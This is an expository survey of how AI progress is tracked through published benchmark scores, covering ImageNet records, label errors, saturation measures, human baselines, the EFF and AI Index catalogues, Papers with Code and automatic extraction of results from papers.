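# Measuring AI progress from published benchmark results: what surveys of the literature can and cannot show

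## What a record of AI progress contains

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually show that a system works by running it on a benchmark, a shared set of exercises, and publishing the score. Many groups use the same benchmarks, so a reader can sort scores from different papers by date and see whether newer systems do better. Since the 2010s, several projects have done this for many benchmarks at once, some by hand and some with databases and software. They hope to learn how fast AI is advancing and on which kinds of work.

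A record of AI progress is essentially a long list of measurements. A measurement is one system's score on one benchmark and metric at one date. A benchmark is a fixed test for a task, consisting of a dataset or set of exercises and a way of scoring the answers. A task is a kind of work for a system to do, such as translating text or naming the object in a photograph. A metric is the rule that turns a system's output into a number, such as the percentage of correct answers.

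### From a paper to a record

The best-known benchmark for image classification comes from ImageNet, a collection of over 14 million images that online workers sorted into more than 20,000 categories. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), an annual contest that began in 2010 used a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images, and tested every entrant on the same hidden images. The official metric was top-5 error, the percentage of images for which none of a system's five guesses matched the recorded label.

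*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, December 2015) introduced ResNet, a neural network of up to 152 layers that had won that year's contest. A collector can fill in six fields from the paper.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | ResNet, six networks combined |
| Dataset | ImageNet classification, test set of 100,000 images |
| Metric | Top-5 error (lower is better) |
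| Value | 3.57% |
| Date | December 2015 |
| Source | He and colleagues |

The ResNet paper reports several error rates on ImageNet, so anyone recording its result has to choose one. With five guesses per image, a single 152-layer network had an error rate of 4.49% on the 50,000 validation images. On the same images, its error rate was 5.71% when the team used a simpler routine that looks at ten standard crops of each picture. With one guess per image, its best error rate was 19.38%. A collector could record any of these as the result for "ResNet on ImageNet" without misreading the paper.

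Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes out everything that goes into a score. In simplified form:

$$\text{score} = h(\text{ability};\ \text{procedure},\ \text{budget},\ \text{judge}) + \text{noise}$$

The score belongs to one model, on one version of one benchmark, at one date. The model's ability is the quantity of interest, but it cannot be observed. The function $h$ describes how the test turns ability into a score, and it differs between benchmarks and between versions of the same benchmark. The result also depends on the prompting or testing procedure, the computing budget at test time and the judge or scoring method. The equation lists what a trend line implicitly holds constant, and Costa does not fit it to data. The six-field record includes the model, the benchmark, the date and the metric, but it has no field for the procedure or the budget,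 which in the ResNet case means the crops and the six networks. These are part of the test setup, which covers everything besides the model that affects a score.

### The running best

Most collections reduce their measurements to one line per benchmark. Take five invented scores, in percent correct.

| Date | System | Score | Best so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | A | 62 | 62 |
| November 2020 | B | 71 | 71 |
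| June 2021 | C | 69 | 71 |
| February 2022 | D | 80 | 80 |
| October 2022 | E | 79 | 80 |

The state of the art (SOTA) is the best score published up to a given date, and the SOTA curve joins successive best scores. Here it rises from 62 to 71 to 80. C and E do not appear on it, but if C came within two points of B with a hundredth of the computing power, it may have been the most important of the five results. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, draw the curve as a line and all other results as dots, and note that a system below the line may need fewer resources, show less bias, or be easier to interpret.

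A running best also never comes down. If D's 80 were a mistake, it would stay on the curve until a correction or a higher score replaced it, and E's correct 79 would look like a failure. Flat stretches are hard to interpret because, according to Ott and colleagues, they could mean that methods have stopped improving, that researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or that the test leaves no room for higher scores.

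The ImageNet contest winners listed in *Introduction to Computer Vision* reduced the error rate from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012, 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, after which the organisers retired the classification track. This record of progress depends on which sources the collector uses. The list of winners shows a single step between 2014 and 2015, but papers from the months in between contain three more records: 5.98% from the company Baidu, 4.94% from *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) and 4.82% from a network called BN-Inception.

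### Floor, ceiling and saturation

A score is hard to interpret unless the reader knows what a trivial method would score and what the maximum is. On a two-choice test with equal numbers of each answer, random guessing scores 50% on average. A system that scores 75% is therefore halfway between guessing and a perfect score, and one that scores 52% is barely better than guessing. If nine in ten answers are "no", a trivial method scores much higher, because a program that always prints "no" gets 90%.

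The ceiling is the highest score that the test allows in practice, and errors in the answer key push it below 100%. If the key is wrong on 60 of 1,000 items, a system that answers every item correctly will score 94%, and scoring higher requires reproducing some of the mistakes. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller looked for wrong labels in ten widely used test sets in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021). An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and crowd workers checked flagged items, five workers to an item. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. On average, at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to about 10% for a set of quick drawings. In the ImageNet validation set, 2,916 of 50,000 labels were wrong, or about 6%.

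The 2017 contest winner got down to 2.25% error on a benchmark with many bad labels partly because the test images are a different set from the validation images, but mainly because the metric allows five guesses, so a system can cover both the true label and the one recorded by mistake. The ceiling therefore depends on both the benchmark and the metric. Northcutt and colleagues also found that on the mislabelled items larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did, and did worse against the corrected labels. Part of a gain near the ceiling can thus come from matching wrong labels.

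Saturation is the state in which the best scores are so near the ceiling that the benchmark no longer separates systems. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, make two conditions of it: the top systems are statistically indistinguishable, and they are close to the ceiling. If only the former holds, they call the benchmark stagnated, because a new kind of model may still spread the scores out again. Their index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best score with the uncertainty of that gap:

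$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE_\Delta}$$

Akhtar and colleagues applied the index to 60 language benchmarks and found nearly half saturated. Since nobody knows the true ceiling of most tests, they use the best observed score instead, so five systems bunched together at 30% also get a high value. They also chose to compute the uncertainty term as if a test of 10,000 items had only 100 (the square root), because otherwise very large tests would hardly ever register as saturated. With a best score of 92% and a fifth-best of 90%, that gives an index of about 0.78, which they class as high saturation. Counting all 10,000 items gives an index of practically zero for the same two scores. When they tried both settings on their 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same (a correlation of 0.92), but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same class. The ranking is therefore much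 more reliable than the finding that nearly half the benchmarks are saturated.

### The human baseline

Many records include a human baseline, a line showing human performance. Systems can score above this baseline. On ImageNet they went well past it, and the contest still showed differences between them for two more years.

The human baseline is also much less certain than it looks on a chart. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports results for two people. One labelled 1,500 test images after long practice and had an error rate of 5.1%, which became the standard figure in the literature. The other had an error rate of about 12.0%. The paper also estimates a rate of 2.4% for an "optimistic" human, based on a sample of 204 images. Depending on which figure is used, the contest winners overtook people by 2014 (12.0%), in 2015 (5.1%) or only in 2017 (2.4%).

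*Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet with being the first to beat the human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet. Kaiming He and colleagues had already claimed this in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, ten months before the ResNet paper, for a network with an error rate of 4.94%. The statistical evidence for that claim was weak, because the margin was 0.16 percentage points and the sampling error on a human score from 1,500 images is about 0.6 points. People made mistakes telling apart 120 breeds of dog, for example, or forgot that a category existed. The network failed on scenes that need context, and missed 49% of the letter openers. He and colleagues wrote that their result does not show machine vision to be better than human vision at recognising objects in general.

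### Who wants such records

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, started its own collection because it wanted to know the ratio of hype to real progress, and which types of AI it had to engage with on legal, political and safety matters. Governments have a similar need. On 30 October 2019 the AI Index, a Stanford-based project that compiles statistics on AI, held a workshop there on measurement with more than 150 experts. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises over 40 talks and draws six problems from them: how to define AI, what contributes to technical progress, how to use publication data, and how to measure AI's economic effects, social effects and risks.

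The participants wanted numerical measures of progress but distrusted the ones they had. They noted that work on a single dataset can overstate progress, and that researchers drop easy datasets for harder ones, which interrupts any long series of results. Christopher Potts of Stanford objected to claims of "human-level performance" on language tasks, which are always based on a score on a narrow benchmark. A system with high scores may fail to complete "Father Chrostmas is also known as", while a person would recognise the misspelling and think of Santa Claus. Lars Kotthoff of the University of Wyoming criticised crediting only the overall winner. He proposed using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides credit according to what each entry adds to the others, so that a method that excels on one part of a test gets some credit.

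Ben Goldhaber also presented a forecasting tournament on Metaculus, for which the organisers had written 100 questions of interest to policymakers. It drew 2,700 predictions over a year, and the forecasters' average Brier score on the questions settled by then was 0.146. (The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and what happened; answering 50% to every yes-or-no question gives a score of 0.25.) Questions about future benchmark scores can only be settled if somebody records those scores.

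Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, asked governments to measure AI progress themselves, as they do inflation and road traffic. They argued that facial recognition and faked video had caught governments by surprise, although the underlying research had been public for years and benchmarks such as ImageNet could have tracked it. Better measurement is still needed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adopts the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it is too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists real-time indicators of rapid capability gains among the things the field still lacks.

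### Three inferences

For any of these purposes, a user of published scores has to make three inferences, each of which can fail independently: what the best existing score is, what a system with that score can do, and, from many such scores, how fast the field as a whole is moving.

A collection of benchmark results includes only scores that somebody published and a collector found, so its best score may be lower than the best achieved. Ott and colleagues tested how much their source, the public database Papers with Code, had missed. They read 365 papers that cite one of 20 benchmark datasets and found 14 with a new record score. At that rate, the full pool of 7,595 papers would contain about 291 with records, of which the database held 95, or roughly a third. Because this estimate is based on only 14 papers, the true share could easily be a fifth or a half. The estimate also excludes results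 that companies keep to themselves.

Potts's complaint applies to inferring an ability from a score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a model with 90% accuracy on a programming benchmark may still be unable to build working software. Ott and colleagues report that some language systems with above-human scores had learned quirks of the test data and lost their advantage on data without those quirks.

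The measured pace of progress can depend entirely on whether improvement is calculated in absolute or relative terms. The winning ImageNet error fell by 11.8 percentage points between 2010 and 2012 and by 1.3 between 2015 and 2017, about a ninth as much. In relative terms, it fell by 42% in the earlier period and 37% in the later one, so progress barely slowed. Both calculations are correct. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) makes the same point about countries: the gap between the United States and China may widen on one metric and narrow on a closely related one, and which metric to use depends on how much a further gain is worth.

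Combining many benchmarks does not remove the difficulty, because different measurements seldom cover the same systems. Of the 62 AI systems in a record Costa assembled, only seven had both an estimate of the computing power used in training and a time horizon from the research organisation METR. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. METR had also produced 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, so a trend fitted to those results would depend largely on one organisation's tasks and methods.

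## Catalogues compiled by hand

The simplest way to build a record of AI progress is to read papers, contest results and other people's lists, and copy the scores into a table. Several researchers and one digital-rights group did this in the 2010s, and Stanford's AI Index still does. The compilers' choice of benchmarks affects how fast AI seems to be advancing.

### Six domains of algorithms

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) was an early survey of this kind, covering algorithms in general, with machine learning as only one part. Grace, working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, collected figures on how fast software had improved, hoping to learn how fast AI systems might improve once they could work on their own algorithms. MIRI (2013) defined algorithmic progress as better performance on a fixed amount of computing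 hardware.

Grace called the paper a collection of "first glances". She took numbers that were easy to find, from contests, rating lists, published tables and slides.

| Domain | Pace | Part played by hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Boolean satisfiability (finding values that make a logical formula true) | 5–15% a year | None: the contest uses fixed hardware |
| Games: chess | About 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale, over four decades | About half, with very noisy estimates |
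| Games: Go | About one handicap stone a year, over three decades | About half |
| Factoring large numbers | 5.5 more digits a year, over two decades | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Varies | About half |
| Operations research (mixed integer programming) | Speed doubled every year | None: old and new versions ran on modern hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

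Her main estimate is that gains from better algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from better hardware. She calculates the algorithmic gain by subtracting hardware's approximate contribution from the total improvement. If hardware accounts for half of the total, the two gains are equal (100%), and if it accounts for two thirds, the algorithmic gain is half as large as the hardware gain (50%). Because speed-ups multiply, it makes sense to compare them in doublings. In one class of linear programming problems, algorithms became 3,300 times faster and hardware 1,600 times faster, or 11.7 doublings against 10.6.

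The individual domains vary much more than the main estimate of 50 to 100% suggests. Grace reports that computing power grew ten-thousandfold over the two decades of factoring records, or about 58% a year. Measured in doublings against that rate, the gains in Boolean satisfiability were 10 to 30% as large as the hardware gains, and those in mixed integer programming were about 150% as large. The main estimate therefore fits chess, Go and physics best. It is a reasonable summary of a few noisy cases, but it is not a good way to predict progress in any particular algorithm.

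Grace recognised that selection could inflate her estimates. The physics examples came from reports written to show how much software had contributed, and mixed integer programming had attracted attention because it had improved so much. The satisfiability contest was better evidence because its organisers fixed the test in advance. The three contests she used (2007, 2009 and 2011) supplied 190,074 timings on 3,015 problems. Other researchers, who measured past progress on satisfiability using problems picked afterwards, found much faster progress than the contests did. She advised readers to trust planned assessments over retrospective ones and to treat many of the estimates as optimistic. She also expected well-defined metrics to overstate progress generally, because people work on what they can measure.

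The machine-learning chapter is the most outdated. It relies on reprinted charts and the impressions of researchers, most of whom thought progress had plateaued. The speech researcher Roger Moore thought the error rate on conversational speech was levelling off at 20 to 50%. Four years later, the EFF catalogue marked Switchboard, a benchmark of recorded telephone conversations, as solved. The chapter mentions the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest as an anecdote in an email from the researcher Yann LeCun. AI Impacts, a research group that republished the findings, warns that nobody has updated them since 2013 and that progress in machine learning had sped up by 2017.

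Thompson and Sherry (2022) later used far more sources in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, drawing on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They list Grace's work among earlier studies of particular algorithms.

### The EFF notebook

By 2017, several specialists were keeping lists for their own fields. Rodrigo Benenson ran a website on computer vision, *Who is the Best at X*, also known as *Are we there yet?* Gabriel Synnaeve collected speech-recognition results in *WER are We* (WER is the word error rate, roughly the share of words a system gets wrong). Sarah Constantin wrote *Performance Trends in AI*, which covered several fields.

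The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) merged these lists in its AI Progress Measurement project, launched in June 2017. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) also uses data from Grace, from a collection by Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, from the Swedish Computer Chess Association and from two surveys of question-answering datasets. Where these had gaps, EFF used the research papers. The result is a notebook, a web page that combines text, code and the tables and graphs that the code produces.

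The data form a tree. Problems, such as "Vision", are at the top and can have subproblems, such as "Image classification". Problems and subproblems have metrics, and metrics have measurements. In this notebook, a metric is usually a dataset together with its scoring rule. The ResNet result from the previous section is a measurement (an error of 0.03567, dated 10 December 2015) under the metric "Imagenet Image Recognition", which belongs to the subproblem "Image classification" of the problem "Vision".

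Problems also carry tags. Some name a field, such as "language" or "safety", and three compare the problem with human ability:

- "agi" marks what most capable humans can do, and what an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could therefore do as well.
- "super" marks what only the very best humans, or human organisations, can do.
- "verysuper" marks what neither can do at present.

Eckersley and Nasser call human performance "a very arbitrary standard", and the tags depend heavily on their judgement. They did not tag the problem of avoiding reward hacking (collecting reward in ways the designer did not intend) "agi", because people are prone to it too, as in addiction. The notebook's printed counts include nothing tagged "verysuper".

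A copy of the notebook from late August 2017, with the output of Eckersley and Nasser's counting code, has these totals:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Problems | 57 |
| Problems without any metric | 34 |
| Metrics | 129 |
| Metrics marked "solved" | 61 |
| Metrics marked "not solved" | 27 |
| Metrics marked "?" | 41 |
| Measurements | 1,636 |

Video games for the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s, inflate the share of metrics that are solved. They make up 58 of the 129 metrics and 46 of the 61 solved ones, and one game is counted twice, as "Pit Fall" and "Pitfall!". Without Atari, the solved share falls from 47% to 21% (15 of 71). The games also inflate the solved share for problems tagged "agi", where 56 of 112 metrics are solved and 46 of those 56 are Atari games. Researchers had published scores for dozens of Atari games in tables that were easy to copy, and each game became a separate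 metric, with the same weight in the count as ImageNet.

The "solved" mark is also not always based on a score. Three of the solved metrics have none. For these, the compilers linked to papers describing a method, two for fairness and one for privacy, and manually entered the metric as solved.

The list of 34 problems without a metric may be the most useful part of the notebook, because a database built from published scores would omit them. They include learning from a single example, recognising when an answer is uncertain, explaining a system's decisions and preventing an AI agent from copying itself without limit. Of the 11 problems tagged "safety", ten have no metric. The eleventh, detecting pedestrians and other obstacles, has five metrics but no scores. A detector that misses fewer pedestrians tends to raise more false alarms, and Eckersley and Nasser had not decided how to put this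 trade-off on a single scale.

### Rules and slips

Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors above all for results at or near the best of their date, but also accepted others that were notable or gave a sense of the field. Their other rules were about dates, since researchers often post a paper online before publication and then revise it. If the score stayed the same, contributors were to use the date of the first version. If a revision improved the score, they were to enter either the first score with the first date or both versions separately. Otherwise the record might pair a later score with an earlier date, making progress seem to have come sooner than it did. Contributors linked to a numbered version of the paper to show that they had checked, so an unnumbered link means that someone should check again.

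Eckersley and Nasser admit that they did not carefully check versions for their first hundred or so measurements, about 6% of the August total, which mainly affects the dates. The notebook has other errors that the rules do not cover. For the 2014 ImageNet contest, it gives an error rate of 7.4%, from a network called VGG, although the winning entry had 6.7%. For early 2015, it lists a result of 4.58% labelled "withdrawn" and omits the valid results of 4.94% and 4.82%, so a SOTA curve drawn from this table would run through the withdrawn score. In the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, a reading test, two pairs of systems have identical scores to three decimal places on both metrics, which probably means that someone copied a row twice. One problem is tagged "languge", so the count for "language" is one short.

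The omissions matter more than these errors. The program that imported Benenson's vision results skipped 34 scores because they were in mean average precision, an object detection metric that is higher when a system finds more objects with fewer false alarms. The notebook therefore has no record of progress in general object detection, which Grace had covered four years earlier. For image classification, the notebook has 51 scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures. The best score, 96.53%, dates from February 2015, and the 25 later scores are all lower. A reader cannot tell from the table whether the field had stalled or the compilers had missed better results.

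### The 2017 categories in 2026

Some of the 2017 categories remain relevant. Eckersley and Nasser listed detecting security bugs as a problem without a metric, and tagged it both "safety" and "unsafe" because it helps attackers as well as defenders. The *AI Index Report 2026*, the latest edition of the AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), covers CyBench, a benchmark for such skills. Stanford HAI reports that the standardised data needed to track progress over time still do not exist for fairness, privacy and explainability, all of which had sections in the notebook.

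Writing programs from a description was "a very unsolved problem" in 2017. The best test the compilers could find was Card2Code, in which a system reads the text of a card from one of two fantasy card games and writes the code that implements it. The AI Index now uses SWE-bench Verified, in which a system fixes reported faults in real software projects. Its editors write that performance rose from about 60% in 2024 to close to 100% in 2025. These are apparently percentages of the human baseline, since the same chapter gives raw scores of about 76% and 77% for two leading models from late 2025. Even allowing for the benchmark's defects, this kind of work is no longer "very unsolved".

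The taxonomy was least accurate about how the problems would be solved. Eckersley and Nasser listed understanding scientific and technical documents separately from ordinary reading comprehension, and wrote that "separate efforts" would certainly solve it. They treated language modelling, the prediction of the next word, as one of many problems, alongside translation and speech recognition. Developers have since built general-purpose systems by training large models to predict text, and the same model can now translate, answer questions and write code. In 2017, a specialised system called Aristo scored 61.3% on elementary-school multiple-choice science questions without diagrams. By 2025, according to Stanford HAI, the best models had reached or approached the human baseline on PhD-level science questions. The taxonomy also has no category for operating a computer. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose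 model released in September 2025, scored 61.4% on OSWorld, which tests that skill, and 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

The compilers anticipated this in one entry. Under the problem of building systems that solve a wide range of problems, they proposed the metric "Solve all other solved problems in this document, with a single system". They entered it as unsolved, though the printed list shows a question mark. The idea was good, but the metric as written cannot produce a score, so it is hard to say whether any system has met it since. The test would require one system to play chess, Go and 46 Atari games, transcribe speech, and classify digits and photographs. The three solved metrics for fairness and privacy are methods of training, so it is unclear what solving them would mean for a single system. The target also grows whenever somebody marks another metric as solved.

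### How the AI Index chooses

The main chart in the technical chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* follows 11 benchmarks from 2012 to 2025. They cover image classification, questions about pictures, language understanding, reading, general knowledge, mathematics (two tests), science, problems that combine text and images, computer use and software engineering. ImageNet and the visual question-answering test were already in the EFF notebook, and the reading test is a later version of one that was. Of the other eight, seven did not exist in 2017, and the eighth, AIME, is an American school mathematics contest that researchers adopted as a benchmark only later.

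Stanford HAI describes the benchmarks in the chart as "tasks that can be structurally evaluated", meaning roughly that there is a fixed way to score them. The design of the chart imposes a second condition, because every benchmark needs a human baseline. For each year, the editors take the best model's score and express it as a percentage of the human score:

$$\text{plotted value} = 100 \times \frac{\text{best model's score that year}}{\text{human score}}$$

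A value of 105% means the best model did 5% better than the human baseline. The best model can differ by benchmark and year, so the chart does not show that any single model can do all 11 tasks.

The choice of human baseline matters a great deal for scores near the top of the scale. With the usual human error rate of 5.1%, the 2017 ImageNet winner reaches 103% of human accuracy. Of the other two human error rates, 12.0% would put it at 111% and 2.4% would put it barely above 100%.

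These conditions rule out some kinds of work but leave the editors plenty of choice among the rest. The chapter reports that robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks, and that the best model reads analogue clocks correctly 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. The clock test has both a clear score and a human baseline, but it is not one of the 11 benchmarks in the chart. It would appear there at 56% of the human baseline, while models have reached or nearly reached that baseline on most of the benchmarks shown. A reader who sees only the chart will therefore get a more favourable impression of AI than one who reads the whole chapter.

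Editors can also misread their sources. According to the chapter's highlights, up to 42% of the questions in widely used benchmarks are invalid, with the highest rate in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the accompanying chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real faults among the 50 items that a method flags as most suspicious. If the label is correct, 42% describes how well the method finds bad questions, and the share of bad questions in the whole test could be much lower.

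### Judgement and upkeep

People who compile catalogues by hand can add information that a list of scores leaves out. Grace copied a history of accuracy in parsing (working out the grammatical structure of sentences) from a textbook, with scores of 92.0% in 2005, 90.6% in 2007 and 93.2% in 2008. She included the textbook's warning that the numbers are not directly comparable, so the lower 2007 figure is not evidence that the field went backwards. The EFF notebook similarly notes that scores for the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots, are unstable because the questions change every year. People who compile by hand can also list problems that nobody has measured yet, and Eckersley and Nasser listed 34 of them.

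Totals from a hand-compiled catalogue partly reflect what its compilers chose to include. Most of the solved metrics in the EFF notebook are Atari games, and an average across Grace's domains gives weight to examples that people remembered because they had improved. It is safer to use these catalogues one benchmark at a time and to check any important score against the original paper.

Catalogues are also hard to keep up to date. Data Skeptic's *Progress in AI* recommended the EFF collection as the dataset for forecasting trends in AI, but the notebook has not been updated since 2017. EFF had funding from the Open Philanthropy Project and hoped that other organisations and volunteers would take over. Its compilers had explained missing datasets by writing that "there are a tiny number of us and this is a large task". The AI Index, which began in the same year, is permanently based at a university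 and reached its ninth edition with Stanford HAI's 2026 report. Its main chart has 11 benchmarks, less than a tenth as many metrics as the EFF notebook. The Papers with Code database tried to cover far more with the help of volunteers and software. Eckersley and Nasser had already thought of automating the work. Their notebook's list of problems includes "Extract major numerical results or progress claims from a STEM paper", which they had been doing by hand.

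## Shared databases and automatic extraction

Papers with Code was a free website that linked machine-learning papers to their code and ranked their results in leaderboards, one table of scores per benchmark. Robert Stojnic and Ross Taylor launched it in 2018, according to a history by the online-course company Coursera. Authors and readers could add results themselves, and the site soon covered far more benchmarks than the compilers of the EFF notebook could have covered by hand. Ott and colleagues call it by far the largest dataset of AI benchmark results, but estimate that it had only a third of the record scores.

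### What an entry contained

The site's developers define the format of the records in *sota extractor*, their program for gathering results tables from other collections. A record starts with a task, which can contain subtasks and datasets. Each dataset has a single results table, with a list of metrics and one row per system. A row holds the model's name, the paper's title, URL and date, the value on each metric, and links to code and downloadable trained models. The ResNet result would be a row in the ImageNet table under image classification, with 3.57 in the column for top-5 error.

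The earlier catalogues did not systematically link to code. Such links let a reader inspect the program to find out whether a score comes from one network or six, or run it to see whether the score can be reproduced. Both checks require the program to be complete. In April 2020 the site introduced a checklist for judging how complete published code is. Meta AI's *New code completeness checklist and reproducibility updates* (2020) reports that NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, made the checklist part of that year's submission process.

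Like the six-field record for ResNet, the format has no field for the test setup, so those details would appear only if a contributor wrote them into the model's name. It also has no field for whether higher or lower values are better. The only date it records is the paper's, which allows the dating mistakes that Eckersley and Nasser tried to prevent.

*sota extractor* imports existing results from the EFF tables, NLP-progress (a hand-annotated collection of language results), and RedditSota (a list of the best methods across machine learning). It also copies the official leaderboards of three benchmarks, including the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which has a hidden test set so that teams cannot look up the answers. Scores that EFF's compilers typed in from papers have no such protection, but the two kinds of score look alike once they are in the same format. Importing also copies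 mistakes, such as the withdrawn score and the repeated rows in the EFF tables, unless somebody removes them.

### Growth and closure

In February 2019, Papers With Code had more than 950 tasks, 500 leaderboards and 8,500 papers with code, according to Synced's *Papers With Code Adds State-of-the-Art Features* (2019). Facebook, now Meta, bought the site that December. The site later partnered with the preprint server arXiv so that a preprint's page could link directly to its code. By the middle of 2022, it held the 3,765 benchmarks that Ott and colleagues analysed, all of them in computer vision or language.

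The site went offline in late July 2025, on 24 July according to Coursera. Coursera adds that the next day Julien Chaumond, chief technology officer of the model and dataset host Hugging Face, announced a partnership with Meta to replace it. In *Paper With Code Redirects to GitHub*, forum user cqsyf wrote that researchers noticed on 26 July that their bookmarks led to a GitHub page, and that the team had given no official notice. Niels Rogge, who later revived the site, and the manager who says he handled its purchase for Facebook both say Meta had let it decay.

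Papers with Code has closed, but its GitHub page still offers the full dataset, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* has a copy with about 300,000 rows of links between papers and code and about 2,250 rows of results tables. These counts do not match those in Codesota's *Papers with Code* (2026), which lists 9,327 leaderboards, 5,628 datasets and 79,817 links between papers and code at closure. Codesota presents itself as a successor to the site, so its figures need checking. Both leaderboard counts could be right if each row of the archive holds a whole task, as in *sota extractor*'s format, with about four leaderboards per task. The link counts could also agree if Codesota counted papers and the archive counts every program for each paper. If 9,327 is correct, the number of leaderboards grew about eighteenfold in six and a half years.

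The old data stop in 2025, so every SOTA curve from the archive goes flat at that point. Anyone who used the archive without knowing this would see progress appear to stop on thousands of benchmarks at once.

### Cleaning the data in Vienna

Even when the site was running, researchers had to restructure its data before analysing them. Ott and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Medical University of Vienna, turned the full export of 30 July 2022 into the Intelligence Task Ontology and Knowledge Graph (ITO). An ontology here is a formal hierarchy of categories, and a knowledge graph stores facts as links between items, such as a model, a benchmark and a score. Scripts converted the data, and people then reviewed and rearranged the tasks and metrics by hand in a shared editor.

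In the task hierarchy, for example, "Semantic analysis" contains "Semantic textual similarity" (judging how close two texts are in meaning) and "Word sense disambiguation" (working out which meaning of a word applies). These categories let a researcher ask how semantic analysis has developed without listing every task in it, but the answer depends partly on the curators' judgement about where each task belongs. Eckersley and Nasser made the same kind of judgement about their 57 problems, on a much smaller scale.

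Ott and colleagues used the order of systems on the leaderboards to work out whether a higher value of each metric was better or worse. The direction was consistent for 662 metrics. For another 87, or about one in nine, it differed between benchmarks because of faults in the data, and the group settled these cases by hand. (Their published list has 85 of these decisions, two fewer than the count in the paper's text.) They then inverted every metric on which lower is better, so that all curves would rise with progress.

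Recording the wrong direction for a metric, such as treating higher error as better, can hide all the progress on a benchmark. The winning ImageNet error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, a drop of 87%, but a program that made this mistake would keep 28.2% as the record throughout. Somebody would notice the mistake on a chart of one famous benchmark, but probably not in an average over thousands.

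Deciding for each metric whether higher or lower values are better is also not always enough to rank systems correctly. If a contributor enters error rates in a column headed "accuracy", treating higher values as better reverses the ranking. Only someone who compares the values with the paper will find the mistake.

### From a results table to a record

The Vienna group cleaned results that were already in the database. Getting results into the database was more work, and the documentation of *sota extractor* mentions a plan to extract tasks, datasets and results from papers automatically. A program that does this has to follow roughly these steps.

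1. Find the results table. Papers also have tables of network sizes, training settings and ablations, which are experiments that remove part of a system to see what it contributed. An ablation table can have the same dataset and metric as the main results, so it is easy to confuse with them.
2. Identify the dataset and the metric. The heading of a column may be no more than "top-5 err.", with the dataset named in the caption or in a sentence some pages away. For ResNet, the program must also tell the validation images from the test images, since the error of 4.49% belongs to the former and 3.57% to the latter.
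3. Decide which row is the paper's own system. The ResNet paper compares its result with the earlier ones of 4.94% and 4.82%. A citation next to a row usually means that the system is someone else's, but a paper may also have five versions of its own.
4. Read the number. The same error rate is 3.57 in the ResNet paper and 0.03567 in the EFF notebook, and other papers add a margin of error or a footnote mark to the figure.
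5. Merge the names. "ImageNet-1k" and "ILSVRC 2012" usually mean the same benchmark, while VQA v1 and VQA v2, two versions of a test with questions about pictures, are different ones. A missed merger splits one history into two, and a wrong merger joins scores from tests of different difficulty.

TDMS-IE, which Yufang Hou and colleagues at IBM presented in 2019, was an early system of this kind. (TDMS stands for task, dataset, metric and score.) It went through a list of combinations of task, dataset and metric and judged whether the paper's text supported each one. It therefore could not identify a benchmark that was not on the list, which is a serious weakness in a tool for tracking progress because researchers keep moving to new benchmarks.

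AxCell, a tool for extracting tables and results, followed in 2020, and Papers with Code still hosts it. It works mainly from the tables. It first picks out those that contain results, then labels their cells as models, datasets or metrics, and finally links the numbers to known leaderboards.

Researchers test such programs against records that people made from the same papers. Suppose people found 1,000 results in a set of papers, and the program returns 800, of which 600 are right. Its precision, the share of its output that is correct, is 75%, so a quarter of the scores it adds to a record of progress are false. Its recall, the share of the 1,000 results that it found, is 60%, so the record is missing the other 40%.

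The test depends on the quality of the human records. If they come from a database that lacks two thirds of the record scores, a program may find a genuine result that no contributor entered, and the comparison will count it as an error. The measured precision will then be too low, and the measured recall may be too high if contributors mainly entered the results that are easiest to find.

### How small errors build up

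A test can also count fields or whole records, and this makes a large difference. A record of task, dataset, metric and score is usable only if all four are right. If a program gets each field right with probability $p$, and mistakes in one field have nothing to do with mistakes in another, then

$$P(\text{whole record right}) = p^4$$

If each field is extracted with 95% accuracy and errors are independent, about 81% of records with four fields will be entirely correct. The true share can be higher or lower, depending on whether the mistakes tend to fall in the same records.

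| Each field right | Whole record right, independent mistakes | If mistakes never coincide | If mistakes always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96.1% | 96% | 99% |
| 95% | 81.5% | 80% | 95% |
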